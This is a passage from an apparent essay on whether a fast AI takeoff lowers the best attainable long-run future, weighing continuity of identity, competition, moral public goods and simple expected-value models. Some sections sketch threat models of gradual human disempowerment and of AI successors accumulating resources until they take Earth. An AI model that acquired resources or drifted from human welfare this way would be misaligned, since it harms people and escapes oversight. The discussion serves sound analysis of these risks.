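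Brennan considers this question under the heading of humanity's loss, using the example of *Homo erectus*. Our evolution from *Homo erectus* was so gradual that every child was much like its parents, yet hardly anyone today feels part of a shared culture with *Homo erectus*. Brennan suggests that we might care more if the change had happened within the last few hundred years, but then admits that this interest would probably be scientific curiosity. Brennan concedes that enhanced people would become alienated from us, but thinks the loss could be worth it if each generation had chosen the change as an improvement.

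Those repeated choices are weaker evidence than they seem. By the tenth vote, the first nine enhancements have partly shaped the voters' minds and values. The voters may sincerely approve of a world that the first voters would have hated, even if each generation's step was small. People who decided on the whole change at once would at least judge it by the values they started with, although they might not understand what they were choosing.

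Small steps can also be quick. Twenty steps could take twenty minutes. Living with each change takes longer. Someone given a better memory, for example, would need time to use it, find out which friendships survive it, and decide whether to go on. Even that might not take much calendar time for an uploaded mind, which could live through three centuries in a week if it ran about 15,700 times as fast as a human brain. For people with ordinary brains, changes made over the same week would be very abrupt.

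### Growing up

Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman could be very good for most people. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he defines a posthuman as a being that far exceeds today's human maximum in at least one of three capacities: staying healthy, thinking, or feeling and responding emotionally. He separates whether it would be good to be such a being from whether it would be good for us to become one. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs might not benefit from turning into Haydn, because he would have to lose all his memories, goals and personality.

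A person who became posthuman could keep much more of herself than Bloggs would. Bostrom thinks the case for her survival is strongest if the change adds capacities without removing old ones, happens gradually over a long period, and proceeds by steps she freely and competently chooses. She should also still be able to use her old capacities and keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the change should make sense as part of her life story. Only one of these conditions is about time, but others would be hard to meet in a week. Few people could make a long series of competent choices about their own minds that quickly, and their friends might not adapt in that time.

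Bostrom doesn't think all the conditions are necessary. He points out that we accept great changes from migration, religious conversion and growing up. An adult has much greater mental abilities than she had as a baby and remembers nothing of that time, but nobody thinks it was bad for her to grow up. If a strict standard of identity rules out becoming posthuman, it probably rules out growing up too. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, an imaginary future self promises that the transformation can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult.

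The comparison is a better defence of the end state than of reaching it suddenly. If a baby woke up as a thirty-year-old, she would have missed her childhood, and most people would think that a serious loss even if her adult life was excellent. But they would still much prefer that to her dying as a baby. Missing the stages in between can be bad, but much less bad than missing what comes after them.

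A person's prospects can change suddenly without the person changing. Bostrom mentions a man on death row who expects to live for one more day and then receives a pardon. His life expectancy rises to forty years, 14,610 times what it was, and he is still the same man. A treatment that ended ageing overnight would be similar. The continuity argument doesn't apply to these changes, which could be among the most valuable things a fast takeoff brings.

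Bostrom replies to the third premise that the gains could far exceed the losses. Posthumans could have all the thoughts and feelings that humans can have, and many more. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and has no reason to think the valley contains everything worth finding. If posthumans did tire of our art, they could make better art. But he sees no reason why they should tire of ours, since someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song.

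This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human life is the best kind there could be. It is less convincing to someone who values particular things because they are hers. Most parents wouldn't swap their child for a cleverer and happier one, and a people might feel the same about its language. But these attachments are to things that exist now. They give people a reason to keep those things, and keeping them is compatible with a fast takeoff as long as nobody forces people to give them up.

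### The pleasure of getting better

Continuity might also matter for the shape of a life or a history. It could be better to start low and climb steadily than to spend the same time at the top. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this in Fun Theory, a series of posts about what would make life worth living when technology could solve nearly every practical problem. In one post, *High Challenge*, he imagines progress ending with people staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

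*Continuous Improvement* (2009) starts from the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to good fortune. In the early studies, lottery winners were not significantly happier than average after a few years or even months. If this still held after a takeoff, a sudden leap to paradise might bring a wonderful year followed by ordinary contentment. People would have to keep improving their lives to go on feeling the benefit.

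Steady improvement reaches its limit quickly. Yudkowsky jokingly calculates that pleasure in a physical brain could increase by a factor of about 10⁴⁷ before the chemicals involved collapsed into a black hole. At 10 per cent a year, people would reach that limit in less than 1,200 years. If the limit were a more modest thousand times today's level, improvement could continue for about 73 years at 10 per cent a year, or three centuries at 2.3 per cent. A transition that took people straight to the limit would leave no further improvement to come.

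People could perhaps redesign their brains so that they never got used to good things. Yudkowsky isn't sure they should, because good times may feel good partly by comparison with worse ones, and because the change would come close to tampering with boredom, which keeps people looking for something new. But if the redesign worked, a rising path would no longer have this advantage.

A mind that gets smarter too quickly may also miss things it would have enjoyed. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* points out that problems that could occupy apes for years bore humans, and that human problems would bore smarter minds. Someone who jumped ten levels of intelligence would find the puzzles on the levels they skipped too easy. But Yudkowsky suggests that the number of enjoyable problems grows exponentially with intelligence. If each level has ten times as many as the one below, all the lower levels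 together have only about a ninth as many as the top one. If each has twice as many, the lower levels together have almost as many as the top one, and skipping them would be a much bigger loss.

If the value of a future is just the sum of the value of its years, even a large loss of this kind would hardly affect the ceiling. Suppose civilisation lasts for a billion years and an abrupt transition removes three centuries of gradual change. For this to lower the total by even 1 per cent, each of those lost years would have to be worth about 33,000 later ones. The loss could matter much more if the way a civilisation began affected the value of everything that came later, as a ruined first chapter might spoil a novel. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's multiplying model, continuity could be one of the factors. If a broken history scored 0.7 on that factor forever, the ceiling would fall by 30 per cent.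 But it isn't obvious why one week in the distant past should make the life of someone living half a billion years from now 30 per cent less valuable.

### Can people go back?

Skipping a stage limits how good the future can be only if nobody can live through that stage later. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world in which people have already skipped most stages. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom worries less about the end of paid work than about what he calls deep redundancy. Machines could do almost anything better than people, including things people now do for their own benefit. For example, nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could keep their muscles fit while they slept, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into their brains.

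Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such a world. People could have intense experiences of beauty, and AI could give them difficult tasks that used all their abilities, which he calls artificial purpose. *Book Review*, from Astral Codex Ten, gives climbing Everest as an example. People who could hire a helicopter still climb it on foot, and nobody thinks the helicopter makes the climb pointless.

Novelty is harder to renew. At one, a child can find a toy xylophone more interesting than any lecture she will hear as an adult, because so much of the world is still new to her. Bostrom suggests that a life that had stopped developing needn't be dull, and compares it to a kaleidoscope that makes endless new patterns within fixed rules. He also points out that some pleasures don't depend on novelty, so a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be as good as one you had a century earlier.

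People might even be able to return to an earlier stage. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without utopian technology, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. The reviewer extends the idea to zones where people could give up knowledge and intelligence they regretted having. Someone might also spend a century as Napoleon in a simulation, with little or no memory of any other life. If this worked, people who had reached the final society in a week could go back and live through every stage they had missed, and the experience might feel exactly as it would have if the change had been gradual.

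Still, during a slow transition people would cure diseases that nobody else could cure and settle arguments whose answers nobody knew, whereas in a zone or a simulation, a cure would already exist outside or the patients wouldn't be real. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which Hammerton describes, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and deep redundancy would make that impossible. Bostrom answers with a theory that people can also find meaning by loving and appreciating what is good. Hammerton finds this theory plausible but thinks Bostrom doesn't properly defend it against its rivals or show how much pleasure would make up for a lack of meaning.

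Being needed is the best example of something that a fast transition could permanently take away. But doctors are needed because people are ill, so prolonging the period in which human doctors matter means prolonging the illness. A patient might reasonably object to waiting twenty years for a cure so that a human could have the satisfaction of finding it. A slow transition also only postpones the loss, because human effort is just as redundant in the final society.

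### Fast machines and slow lives

The second premise, that an abrupt transition breaks continuity, treats a rapid rise in machine intelligence as a rapid change in human life. Sarma (2017) argues in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the two are different. The phrase "intelligence explosion" makes people imagine a world in upheaval, but takeoff speed measures how quickly AI systems become more intelligent. Sarma thinks that if the systems have the right goals, a takeoff of minutes, hours or days would be less disruptive than one of months or years, because far more capable systems would act with more care and insight.

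Such systems could plausibly also adjust the pace of human change, though Sarma doesn't say so. An aligned superintelligence might cure the worst diseases immediately but introduce mind-altering technologies over centuries, if people wanted that. It could warn people which changes they would regret, or help a community keep its language. The transition might then be gentler than thirty years of struggling with half-understood technology and systems only slightly smarter than people.

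This works only if people can keep to the slower pace. If one country allows radical enhancement and its citizens become far more productive, its neighbours may feel they have to follow, even if nearly everyone would have preferred to wait. The same could happen between individuals. Brennan would let people who had fallen far behind an enhanced society catch up through radical enhancement, but describes the choice as a kind of psychological euthanasia. An aligned AI might help enforce an agreement to go slowly, but people would have to reach the agreement first, and some would strongly object to it.

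Pacing also couldn't restore the feeling of being needed. Once superintelligence existed, a chemist would know that she could ask it for the answer she was looking for. If it refused to tell her, it would be setting her a puzzle. Even if her laboratory, her town and her own mind stayed the same for a century, her work would have changed immediately. Sarma's argument therefore answers most of the worries about identity and culture, but not this one.

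### A week or three centuries

Suppose two histories lead to societies with the same technology, institutions and population, whose members are equally happy. In one history, everyone goes from today's life to the final society in a week, while in the other the change takes three centuries, or about ten generations. Unless someone gives the people in the fast history false memories, only those in the slow one will remember a long common history. The question is how much that difference is worth.

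On the total view, gradual change adds very little value. The quick route gives the final society an extra 300 years, which is 0.00003 per cent of a billion-year future. The slow route spends those years on gradual change instead. Whichever is better, the choice barely affects how good the long-run future can be, unless people without a long common history have worse lives indefinitely. They probably wouldn't, since after a few thousand years they would have a long history of their own.

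Person-affecting views give much more weight to people alive now. Weir quotes Bostrom's figure that 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, about a million would die during the week and about 16 billion during the three centuries. Unless treatments for ageing came early, nobody alive today would reach the final society by the slow route. So for present people, the quick route is much better if they survive it. If the intuitive view of identity is right and the change replaced everyone with a convincing copy, the result would be a catastrophe that nobody noticed. People could reduce that risk by accepting the medical treatments and refusing, at least for a while, to replace their brains.

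Perfectionists think a future is better the more its people develop and use their highest abilities. Bostrom points out that if the highest human ability is reason, this is an argument for becoming posthuman, and a perfectionist who cares only about the abilities themselves would have no reason to prefer the slow route. But many perfectionists also care about achievement. Bostrom compares posthuman abilities to health, which is worth having however you get it, rather than to an Olympic medal, which is worth little if you cheated. If a civilisation's wisdom is more like a medal, the three-century history has something the quick one lacks, because ten generations worked for what they had. This would noticeably limit how good the quick history could become only if its unearned beginning also made all the later achievements less valuable, which is possible, but a strong claim. The people in the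 quick history also did something difficult when they built a superintelligence that served them well.

The comparison leaves out a third history, which may be better than either. People could develop superintelligence in a week, use it to end ageing, and then spread the other changes over three centuries. The same people could then live through all of the changes, whereas the slow route is gradual for humanity as a whole but each person lives through only a small part of it. They could keep their friends and memories, and change their minds about the next step. Their work wouldn't be necessary in the way that a doctor's is now, and they would have to resist the temptation to hurry. But a fast takeoff followed by slow human change could preserve more continuity within a single life than a slow takeoff would.

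## Could a slow transition lower the ceiling instead?

A slow pace of change protects friendships, languages and careful decisions only if people can maintain it. When many groups compete and some grow faster than others, nobody may be able to control the pace. Competition might then erode the things people value over a long transition, whereas a short transition might end the competition before it did much damage. If so, the one-month takeoff could leave better futures open than a slower one.

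### A future that nobody chose

Something like this happened when farming spread. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Most people probably wouldn't have chosen this change, and nobody at the time could have organised the world to prevent it.

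In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses this example to introduce what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition might settle into a stable state where the most efficient way of life stays dominant forever. It might also change what the competitors want, which is a more serious threat to the ceiling. Even if someone later ended the competition and chose a direction for the world, competition would already have shaped the values behind that choice.

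Societies today are still free to do many things that put them at a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, most people now live far above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can produce only so much wealth, population growth could eventually bring them back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage, but it would have that time if technology slowed down. The second reason directly supports a fast takeoff, because a society that passes through a stage quickly spends less time under its pressures.

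### How competition could wear values away

Bostrom described the process in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, digital minds can copy themselves cheaply, so their numbers grow until they earn barely enough to pay for the hardware they run on. Minds that spend part of their time on play, art or friendship earn less than minds that only work, so they make fewer copies. After many rounds of copying, nearly everyone is descended from the minds that only worked.

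In another scenario, digital minds replace their own faculties with standard modules that do the same jobs better. Each replacement makes a mind more productive, but after enough of them there may be no conscious person left. The economy could keep growing and producing new inventions with nobody to enjoy them. Bostrom also asks whether art and humour would be useful enough to survive. They may have evolved partly as ways to show off one's abilities, but digital minds could probably prove theirs in ways that use fewer resources.

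*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary people could lose influence without any mind uploading or sudden jump in AI ability. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over this work, companies depend less on human employees, and governments can tax AI companies instead of wages. Citizens can still vote and complain, but they can no longer threaten to withhold anything the government needs. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies can use their growing economic power to influence the laws and culture that might otherwise have restrained them.

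A slow transition could lower the ceiling even if it starts well. Suppose the first AI systems care about people, no system gets far ahead of the rest, and everyone agrees to leave Earth alone. The systems still build successors, and some of these are slightly more inclined than others to acquire resources. Those successors end up with more resources and build more successors. While the solar system has plenty of unused material, this does humans little harm. When that material runs out, Earth and its sunlight become valuable to systems that may be many generations removed from those that made the agreement. AI generations could be very short, so this might take decades rather than millennia.

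Human values need not lose out in the long run, even though human workers almost certainly can't stay competitive. A retired shareholder does no work and still gets an income from other people's labour. Similarly, people could own AI systems that compete on their behalf, and spend the proceeds on whatever they think is good. For that to last, their property has to be secure, and caring about something other than growth mustn't put them at too much of a disadvantage.

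### What one percentage point does

A simple example illustrates the size of that disadvantage. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its growth on things it values, such as music and looking after the weak, and so grows by 9 per cent. After t years, the second group has (1.09/1.10)ᵗ times as much as the first, which is about 0.63 times as much after 50 years and 0.01 times as much after 500.

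| What happens | Second group's share of all resources |
|---|---|
| Both grow for 50 years | 39% |
| Both grow for 500 years | 1% |
| Growth stops when total resources have grown a thousandfold (about 75 years) | 33%, permanently |
| Growth stops when total resources have grown a millionfold (about 150 years) | 20%, permanently |
| The first group conquers the second once it is three times as large (about 120 years) | 0% |

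If property is secure, the second group never becomes poor, and after 50 years it has 74 times as much as it started with. Its small share matters only because there is a limit to what anyone can own. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, and the first group will never use its resources well, the ceiling equals the second group's final share. When growth stops after a thousandfold increase, that share is a third.

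If property isn't secure, the second group loses everything in year 120. Its decline before then is so gradual that it might not have seemed worth contesting.

A short takeoff wouldn't automatically prevent this. If everything in the example happened ten times faster, total resources would grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years instead of 75, and the second group would still end up with a third. The outcome depends on how much growth takes place before the competition ends and how much of that growth each group gives up. Speed would help only if it ended the competition at an earlier stage of growth, or if the competition moved at a fixed pace and a fast takeoff left time for fewer rounds.

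### Would a fast takeoff end the competition?

A slow transition might lower the ceiling, because a fast takeoff can turn a head start of a few months into an overwhelming lead that could allow one country to take over the world. A world government could then ban practices that competition would otherwise reward.

Even a milder acceleration might be enough. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar change could raise the share of a country that now has 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. But he also points out that several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, and then none would get far enough ahead.

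If one country did win, the future would depend on its rulers, whose rule might be much worse than the competition it ended. A world government might also fail later. Even if it lasted a million years before breaking up into rival states, competition would start again with most of the future still to come. Some competition would probably continue inside it too, between officials, companies or the AI systems that helped it govern.

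This is still a real argument for a fast takeoff. Suppose competition between many powers would almost certainly destroy everything valuable, while a single ruler has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wise enough to aim for the best future and then achieving it. By the one-in-a-thousand standard, the best future is open under the ruler but closed under competition. The argument depends on competition being that destructive and that hard to stop, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

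### Waiting until it is safe

The second group in the example falls behind because it spends as it goes. If it cared mainly about the long run, it could reinvest everything, match the other group's growth, and start spending once there was nothing left to compete for. At 10 per cent a year, resources grow a thousandfold in about 73 years. The group would then have half of everything, instead of a third, for as long as civilisation lasted. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013. Christiano later called the general idea strategy-stealing, because people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and differ only in how they use it.

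The plan works only if a group can eventually relax without losing what it has. That could happen if defence becomes much easier than attack. Assadi compares this to hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese, who kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Space might offer similar protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, and long before that, attacks over long distances may take too many resources to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether they will, and if defence never becomes easy enough, the group can never safely stop preparing to fight.

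The group also has to want the same things at the end as at the beginning. It will have passed its plans on to many generations of successors, and making sure that they share its values takes effort. A rival that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the checks and experiment more freely. If the checks reduce the group's growth by a hundredth, from 10 per cent to 9.9, its share falls to 39 per cent after 500 years. The group that gave up a tenth of its growth fell to that share after only 50 years. So patience greatly slows the loss of share, but may not stop it completely.

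Groups that care about more than spreading can't copy some of the strategies open to a group that wants only to spread. Suppose a fleet can reach the next galaxy slightly sooner if it burns up most of the galaxy it is leaving. A group that wants only to spread can do this every time, but a group that wants to fill galaxies with happy people would be destroying what it came for. People who refuse to lie, or who need to protect fragile human bodies from attack, could be at a similar disadvantage. How much this matters depends on the physics of space travel and on whether anyone who wants only to spread ever gets started.

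A world run by such groups might not be worthless. They would need to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious. They might also find it useful to cooperate. Today's world contains many good things even though evolution produced much of it. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most competitive way of life were also the best, so even a fairly pleasant world of this kind could fall far short of the ceiling.

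### Stopping the race by agreement

Competitors would often prefer to stop. If two countries build up huge arsenals only because each fears the other, both would be better off with small ones, so they have good reason to make a deal if they can trust each other to keep it. Such a deal doesn't work with a rival that wants growth or weapons for their own sake, because stopping would mean giving up what it wants. Others would have to prevent such a rival from arising or contain it while it was still small.

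People sometimes make such deals without a government over them. In the 1970s, the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishermen enforced the rules themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

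Competition between AI-driven states would be harder to control. Each state would need to know that the others weren't secretly building faster-growing systems. New technology may help. Assadi suggests that states could put large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce their agreements. But technology also helps people cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write harmless-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly pass fake warheads as real. The winning program did this by changing the number of bytes it analysed.

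Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future, and that it is hard to see how anything else could. If nothing else can, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least as high as the chance of all three being absent. Assadi gives no figures, but suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50 per cent chance of no strong advantage for defence if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 15 per cent.

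That figure is worrying, but it leaves up to an 85 per cent chance of escape, far more than one in a thousand. For someone with roughly these beliefs, competition mainly threatens the expected share. It would lower the ceiling only if, by the end of the transition, the people who wanted to stop it had lost the power or the desire to do so.

One clear advantage of a slow transition is time to negotiate treaties and build the means to check them, both of which take years. People also have time to notice what they are losing. If wages collapsed in the fifth year of a thirty-year takeoff, voters could demand part-ownership of AI while governments still needed their support. In a one-month takeoff, wages would collapse and voters would lose their influence at almost the same time.

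But people have to notice the right things. They could easily see falling wages, but might not see that each generation of AI systems cared slightly less about human welfare than the last. Even a thirty-year takeoff could be fast compared with lawmaking. If AI companies released a new generation every month, there would be 360 generations in that time, while a parliament that passed one major law on AI every two years would have only 15 chances to respond.

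### Paying for what everyone wants

People could also lose the best futures without being conquered or changing their values, because nobody provides the things that everybody wants a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Everyone cares a thousand times more about simulations of themselves than about the same amount of flourishing, so if they choose separately, they all choose the simulations. But if they all agreed to choose flourishing, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which would make them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

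In this example, flourishing in distant galaxies is a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons whether or not they benefit personally. Relief of distant poverty is a present-day case. But everyone would most like the others to provide the good. Each person would do best to keep their own galaxy for simulations while the other 999,999 people filled theirs with flourishing.

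How much people spend on shared goods depends on how widely power is spread and whether people can act together. Forethought works through a world with $100 trillion and ten billion people, who want some basic comforts, care a good deal about simulations of themselves, and care very slightly about a shared good. Neither a single ruler nor ten billion people acting separately would spend anything on the shared good. But if the ten billion can commit to act together, each person who gives up a dollar gets $10 billion spent on it, and together they spend $99 trillion.

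In that example, people want simulations and the shared good without limit. If they instead get less and less from each extra dollar, spreading power without coordination can be worse than having one ruler. Suppose the satisfaction people get from private and shared goods rises with the square root of spending on each, and they give the shared good a tenth as much weight. With 10,000 people, Forethought's equations give these results:

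| Who decides | Share of resources spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One ruler | about 1% |
| 10,000 people acting separately | about 0.0001% |
| 10,000 people acting together | about 99% |

The ruler spends more than the 10,000 separate owners do because he has only one set of private wishes to satisfy first, and he runs out of wishes worth spending on. So if a slow transition keeps power widely spread but leaves people unable to act together, resources could be used worse than under a dictatorship.

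The results don't hold for every kind of preference. Many people today seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes, however much good it does. If that continued, neither the spread of power nor coordination would make a difference. And if people wanted only a limited amount for themselves, a ruler might spend more on shared goods than a coordinated population, because only one person's wants would have to be met first. Even a ruler who wanted endless simulations of himself might pay for shared goods if he believed that similar minds elsewhere in the universe would choose as he did, since his choice would then be evidence that others were spending an enormous amount on them too. But he would need an unusual view of rational choice, which he might not hold.

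Voluntary agreements probably wouldn't be enough to fund shared goods. Suppose 1,000 people each value a shared good 1 per cent as much as their private ones. Each can sign a contract to pay a dollar towards it, which takes effect if 90 per cent sign. Forethought calculates that the contract would succeed only about a third of the time, because people hope that enough others will sign without them. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001 per cent as much as private goods, a successful contract would give each person $900 of value for $1, but it would almost never succeed. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours widely shared power together with a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for.

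A government with that power could also use it badly. Voters might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to keep vast regions of space empty. Nationalists might prefer to fund national projects with their fellow citizens rather than something all of humanity values. Taxation helps people get what they jointly want, so it raises the value of the future only to the extent that what they want is good.

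### What a slow transition would need

A slow transition protects the best futures only if people can make rules that bind everyone, including the competitors who would gain most by breaking them. They need property protections so that a slower-growing group doesn't lose everything to a faster one, taxes to fund things that everyone values but only a little, and some way to stop agents that want growth for its own sake. A single world government might provide all this, but so might a group of states with a treaty, if they could check each other's compliance.

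The rules could be narrow. A ban on AI systems that exist only to spread themselves would leave nearly every other way of life open, and companies could still compete for customers. A broader ban on growth or new ideas might protect present values but keep people from discovering better ones. Even narrow rules would need strong enforcement, though, and whoever controlled the enforcement could misuse it.

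They would also have to come early. In the growth example, a rule that both groups must spend a tenth of their growth on something other than more growth would keep their shares equal indefinitely. The second group starts with half of all resources, so it is in a good position then to insist on such a rule. Without the rule, its share falls to a quarter by year 120 and to 1 per cent by year 500, by which time the first group would have little reason to agree.

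## Under which conditions does an abrupt transition lower the ceiling?

A fast takeoff might let one ruler fix the world's values permanently, while a slow one might give competition time to erode them. Either might also change the chance that anyone survives. These effects are hard to compare without a common measure.

### Four factors

The following model doesn't come from any published work, though it builds on MacAskill's division of the future's value into survival and flourishing:

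expected long-run value = P × M × C × S

P is the chance of survival, M is the physical ceiling, C is the attainable ceiling, and S is the expected share, as before. The model assigns every catastrophe a value of zero and excludes futures worse than extinction. For now, M equals 1. The other numbers below are invented.

| Case | P | C | S | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
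| Higher ceiling | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| Higher ceiling, lower survival | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Higher share | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| Higher ceiling that only the luckiest futures reach | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.0801 |

If a slower takeoff raised the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.6 and changed nothing else, the expected value would rise from 0.08 to 0.096. The slower takeoff would be worth choosing even if it made survival less likely, as long as the probability of survival stayed above 0.08/(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.67. Raising the ceiling to 0.625 would increase the expected value as much as removing every risk to survival.

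Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.24 also gives 0.096, but people can make up a shortfall in the share later, but not a lost ceiling. Suppose later generations become much wiser and achieve a share of 0.8 whatever anyone does now. The expected value is then 0.384 with a ceiling of 0.6 and 0.32 with a ceiling of 0.5. The early work on the share has made no difference, while the higher ceiling still raises the expected value by a fifth.

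S is an average over everything that might happen later, so a good estimate of it already includes the chance that people will put things right. Adding that chance to the 0.096 would count it twice. But it is easy to forget this chance when estimating S, and so overestimate how much an early improvement in the share will achieve.

Raising the ceiling can also add little value if few futures improve. With a ceiling of 0.5 and a share of 0.2, the average surviving future is worth 0.1. Suppose a slow takeoff improves only the best one in a thousand of these futures, from 0.5 to 0.6. The ceiling rises to 0.6, but the average rises only to 0.1001, so the share falls to about 0.167. This gain is one two-hundredth of what it would be if the share stayed at 0.2, and a fall in the probability of survival from 0.8 to 0.799 would more than cancel it.

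A higher ceiling is therefore worth a lot only if ordinary futures improve along with the best ones. A fairer division of space would improve both if it kept a sixth of the stars from going permanently to people who would waste them, because every future would then have more usable resources. A reform that gave a dictatorship a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming wise, when it otherwise had none, would raise the ceiling without improving ordinary futures.

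### What would have to be true

An abrupt transition lowers the ceiling only if it permanently rules out some futures, those futures include the best ones, no remaining possible future is nearly as good, and the speed itself causes this loss. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Suppose a government responds to a one-month takeoff by suspending elections and handing the police over to an AI system. If its successors restore elections 40 years later, the transition has not permanently removed any options. To lower the ceiling, the government would have to stay in power indefinitely or make a decision that no later government could overturn, such as one about who owns the distant stars.

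A permanent change can also leave the best futures possible. For example, making dictatorship impossible wouldn't lower the ceiling if the best futures are free societies. But it would lower the ceiling if competition would ruin every free society and only a wise dictator could have prevented that.

An abrupt transition sometimes rules out the best possible future but leaves another that is almost as good. For example, a fast takeoff might end a musical tradition before anyone records it, and the best possible future might have included that music. If people can still create other music nearly as good, the ceiling may drop only from 0.9 to 0.8999.

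Substitutes are much harder to find if the values of different goods multiply instead of adding up. An abrupt transition that permanently halves the best possible score on one of five equally important goods lowers the ceiling by a tenth if their values add up, but by half if they multiply.

Finally, the ceiling may be low after an abrupt transition for reasons other than speed. If a dictator already controls the only country that can build superintelligence, wants to fix his own values forever, and could do so after a thirty-year transition as easily as after a one-month one, the ceiling is low because he is in charge. Speed would be responsible if it had put him in charge, for example by turning his country's three-month lead into an overwhelming one.

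### Speed or date?

The effect of a takeoff's speed is harder to separate from the effect of its date, because two takeoffs of different lengths can't both start and end at the same time. A takeoff that begins in 2030 might end within a month or last until 2060. If the slow one leaves better futures open, the reason could be that people spent thirty years living with steadily improving AI, or that they had thirty more years to write treaties, which they might have written just as well without the AI.

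A takeoff that starts in 2060 and lasts a month would show which explanation is right:

| Takeoff | Ceiling if extra years are what help | Ceiling if experience with AI is what helps |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in 2030, lasts a month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Starts in 2030, lasts thirty years | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Starts in 2060, lasts a month | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If a slow takeoff helps only by providing extra years, a thirty-year pause followed by a fast takeoff would be just as good. Some of the benefits of a slow takeoff probably do come from the extra years alone. For example, countries could negotiate over the ownership of space without any superhuman AI to advise them. But people can't find out which rules for digital minds work badly until they live with some digital minds. Only benefits of this second kind are a reason to stretch out the takeoff itself, though a pause might be harder to arrange than a slow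 takeoff.

The chance that all the conditions hold may be fairly small even for someone who finds each of them plausible. Suppose you think an abrupt transition has a 60 per cent chance of permanently closing off some futures. If it does, you give a 50 per cent chance that these include the best ones, then a 50 per cent chance that there is no good substitute, and then a 40 per cent chance that speed is the cause, with each estimate assuming the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying these gives a 6 per cent chance that speed lowers the ceiling.

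If an abrupt transition lowered the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.5, and the value of ordinary futures fell in proportion, the future would lose a sixth of its value. A 6 per cent chance of this is an expected loss of 1 per cent. With survival at 80 per cent, avoiding that loss would justify a fall in survival of up to 0.8 percentage points. So someone with these beliefs shouldn't choose a slow takeoff for the sake of the ceiling if it would add a full percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If they put the chance of a lower ceiling at 30 per cent, they could accept up to four points of added risk.

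### The shape of history

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares ways of changing the future by drawing history as a curve. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value civilisation produces per year at time t. If civilisation ends at time τ, the total value of its future is the area under the curve from now until then, which equals the average height v̄ times τ.

The method works only if value can be assigned to particular times and added up. It therefore leaves out value that depends on the shape of a whole history. If a steady climb is better than the same years in another order, the method misses the difference, because the area under the curve is the same either way.

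Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve:

- An advancement moves everything earlier by a fixed number of years, δ.
- A speed-up makes all of later history run faster by a factor k, so that what would have taken 101 years takes 100.
- A gain adds a fixed amount, g, to the value of every year.
- An enhancement multiplies the value of every year by a factor m.

The table gives his formulas for small changes, along with an invented example. In the example, civilisation lasts a million years and produces 1 unit of value a year now, 100 on average and 110 at the end, so the total is 100 million.

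| Change | New curve | Effect on total value | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | v(t + δ) | (v(τ) − v(0))δ | 30 years | +0.003% |
| Advancement, end comes sooner too | v(t + δ) | −v(0)δ | 30 years | −0.00003% |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | v(kt) | (v(τ) − v̄)(1 − 1/k)τ | 1% faster | +0.1% |
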